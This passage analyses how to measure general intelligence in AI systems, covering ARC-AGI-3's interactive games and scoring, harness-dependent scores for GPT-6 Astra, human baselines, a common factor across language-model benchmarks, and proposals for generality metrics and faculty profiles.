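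Developers can prepare a model for the test even when its puzzles are secret. They can have the model invent similar puzzles, attempt them, check its own answers and train on the successful attempts. After millions of these, most of the secret puzzles will at least partly resemble something the model has seen. This is Chollet's second way to produce skill, with data instead of built-in knowledge. A high score on the first two versions is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it was meant to be, for language models as well as for search programs.

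### Games without instructions

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, describes ARC-AGI-3 as the test's first major change of format since 2019. Players have to find things out by acting instead of studying finished examples.

The set has 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

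The foundation has released software that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people recorded. The software is a small, real version of Block's look-up table, and it would be useless on the 110 private games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

If people typically need 10 actions, a player that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A cap limits the reward for being faster than people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 to 5, so a player that finished only the first level, as efficiently as people do, would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

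When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it can hardly have got past the opening levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

The scoring also disadvantages the kind of program that did well in 2020. In a preview contest in 2025, the two leading entries scored 12.58% and 6.71% on three hidden games by trying as many different actions as they could. One used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and the other built a map of the positions it had seen. The preview's rules favoured such methods. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the organisers ranked entries by levels completed, counted actions only to break ties, and left time for up to 96,000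 steps in each game. In the final version, the foundation stops a language model on a level once it has used five times as many actions as people typically need. Deep Blue's search would not help either, because it relied on programmers to supply the rules and the aim.

### What the model may remember

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on September 3, 2026, reported two very different scores for the same model on the same private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the model each new picture and carries out its moves.

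| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the other harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed, the model also keeps its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in its input.

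OpenAI had drawn attention to this problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Bigio and Sanders describe how the official harness of the time discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

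OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation then ran Astra in both harnesses and found a similarly large difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

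The higher score is fairer for comparing models with people, because the people who took the test did not forget their thoughts after each move either. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions too. However, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who relied on a notebook might also score badly under those conditions and still be able to reason.

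A harness can also contain prepared skill, which is a more serious problem. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The strategies people had put into the harness evidently suited one game and not the other. This objection does not apply to Astra's 99.9%, because OpenAI's setup only preserves and condenses what the model has produced.

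### What counts as human performance

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which 458 members of the public played at a centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game they played. A game qualified if at least two people finished it, usually out of about ten. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that the foundation counts only first attempts because it wants to measure learning, not memory.

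Players of the 25 public games finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, according to the published counts. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this leaves out those who got stuck, a score of 100% is well above average human performance. The foundation originally used the second-best player's number of actions, but changed this because a single lucky run could set the standard.

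At maximum effort in OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency, because it thought even a machine that solved the games would need to explore more. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

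Counting only actions lets a model reason before each move for as long as its settings allow, without penalty. This is reasonable for measuring how much experience the model needs, but it is a poor measure of total effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

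### Why a full score is not proof

The foundation praised Astra's result as a major advance but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It says it made clear at the launch that a full score would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite end, whereas much of what people learn to do has none of these features.

This is in some tension with how the foundation had used the test before. When it published the human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The gap between people and machines on these games was its evidence that AGI had not arrived, so a critic may ask what the evidence is now that the gap has closed. The foundation can answer that the games test something necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. That answer is consistent, but it means that the case against calling Astra generally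 intelligent now has to rest on other evidence.

The result is still more informative than a win at chess. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI had seen the private games, and the model had to work out both the rules and the aim. This is good evidence that a language model can learn unfamiliar tasks of this kind within a session, and it weakens the claim that a model with fixed parameters cannot learn. But developers could have trained Astra on many similar games, as they could with the earlier puzzles. The foundation tried to guard against this by making the private games quite unlike the public ones, but it cannot inspect OpenAI's training data.

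The foundation also tested Astra with software that let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. These programs would count as newly acquired skills, but the game is one of the public ones, and recordings of people solving it were already online.

### The common factor in test scores

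ARC-AGI-3 directly tests only how well a machine learns small games. Whether success there suggests success elsewhere depends on whether machines that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed the common factor g in 1904 to explain this. Psychologists extract this factor by calculating the correlation between each pair of tests, then finding the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. If five tests were unrelated, no combination would capture more than 20%, one test's share. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the best combination would capture (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60%. For people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

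Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores existed, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

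The common factor accounted for 90% of the variation between these models. That figure is inflated because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, it fell to 77%, which is still higher than in people. Mitchell's claim that one skill does not predict another in AI systems therefore needs some qualification. A model that is better than its contemporaries at mathematics is usually better at programming too, at least on benchmarks.

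Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. It captured 92% of the variation on the core set among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes the change to developers beginning to specialise, after they had all followed the same approach of using larger models and more data. But each group contained only seven models. He had only four models released since September 2024, tested on four benchmarks, and he acknowledges that these are too few to confirm that a second factor has appeared.

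Krakauer removes the common factor from the test scores and infers from what remains that being better at one thing makes a model worse at another. This is doubtful, because when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces the remainders to sum to about zero. Their average correlation will then be about −0.25 even if there is no trade-off, and Krakauer reports −0.24. His finding that competition mathematics and science still correlate, as do arithmetic and programming, is better evidence of separate groups of skills.

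A strong common factor does not prove that the models have a single general ability. Krakauer notes that the models learn from much the same text and that developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together. He cites Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor that explained 66% of the variance in scores among 591 models and thought it reflected achievement more than intelligence.

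The factor also describes a group of machines rather than any one of them, so adding machines or benchmarks can change it without making any language model more or less general. A calculator would score zero on all five benchmarks, because even the arithmetic is set as word problems. Adding it to the sample would strengthen the factor because it would do badly at everything. If the benchmarks included plain sums and chess positions, a calculator and Deep Blue would each come top in one and bottom in the rest, which would weaken the factor.

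### Measuring the generality of one system

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of generality that applies to one system at a time. Because no system with limited resources can succeed at everything, it counts a system as general if it succeeds at all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. A specialist succeeds at some very hard tasks but fails at some easy ones.

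They plot the system's rate of success, ψ, against difficulty, h, and calculate:

ability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − ability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Ability is the area under the curve. Spread is smaller the more steeply the curve drops from success to failure. Suppose half the tasks in a collection are chess problems and half are word puzzles. A chess program solves every chess problem and no word puzzles, while a person solves all the easy tasks of both kinds and none of the hardest.

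| | Success at difficulty 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | Ability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Chess program | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The two have the same ability and would have the same average score, but the person is five times as general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that very specialised systems could have high ability but low generality.

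The two numbers need to be read together, because a program that fails at everything also has no spread. The result also depends on the collection of tasks. If it contained only chess problems, the chess program could look perfectly general. For a language model, the way difficulty is measured matters too. Many models solve problems that most people find very hard but fail at some that most people find easy. If difficulty is measured by how hard people find a problem, such a model is less general than its total score suggests. A high score for generality would show that the model's abilities were as even as a person's, which critics of its uneven performance deny, but it would not show how the model had acquired them.

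### A profile instead of a score

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out how Google DeepMind would test the ten faculties on its list. They argue that earlier tests don't cover all of human cognition or compare machines with people rigorously enough. The largest gaps are in learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A test of metacognition might check whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it notices its own mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticised this kind of failure after finding that models gave confident ratings based on little evidence.

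Burnell and colleagues would use several secret tasks for each faculty, in different formats, and have an independent body check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The researchers would report the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty instead of adding up the results, so that strength in one could not hide weakness in another. Their published profiles describe imaginary systems because many of the tests do not exist yet.

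A calculator would do well on a small part of reasoning and come last in nearly everything else. Deep Blue might do well on one planning task if that task were chess, but not if the format changed. Requiring a language model to beat the median person on all ten faculties is a stricter test than it sounds. If scores on the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The scores are correlated, so the real number is higher, but many people who clearly have general intelligence would still fail.

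Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. As a partial solution, they would give the human sample the same tools and consider for each test whether a tool would replace the ability being tested, as an internet search replaces memory for historical events.

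Burnell and colleagues also think that a system should keep what it learns. ARC-AGI-3 cannot test this because the player meets each game only once and needs nothing from it afterwards. A language model could get a full score and forget every game by the next day. If it also passed DeepMind's tests of learning and memory, its supporters could answer the objection that whatever it learns disappears when the conversation ends.
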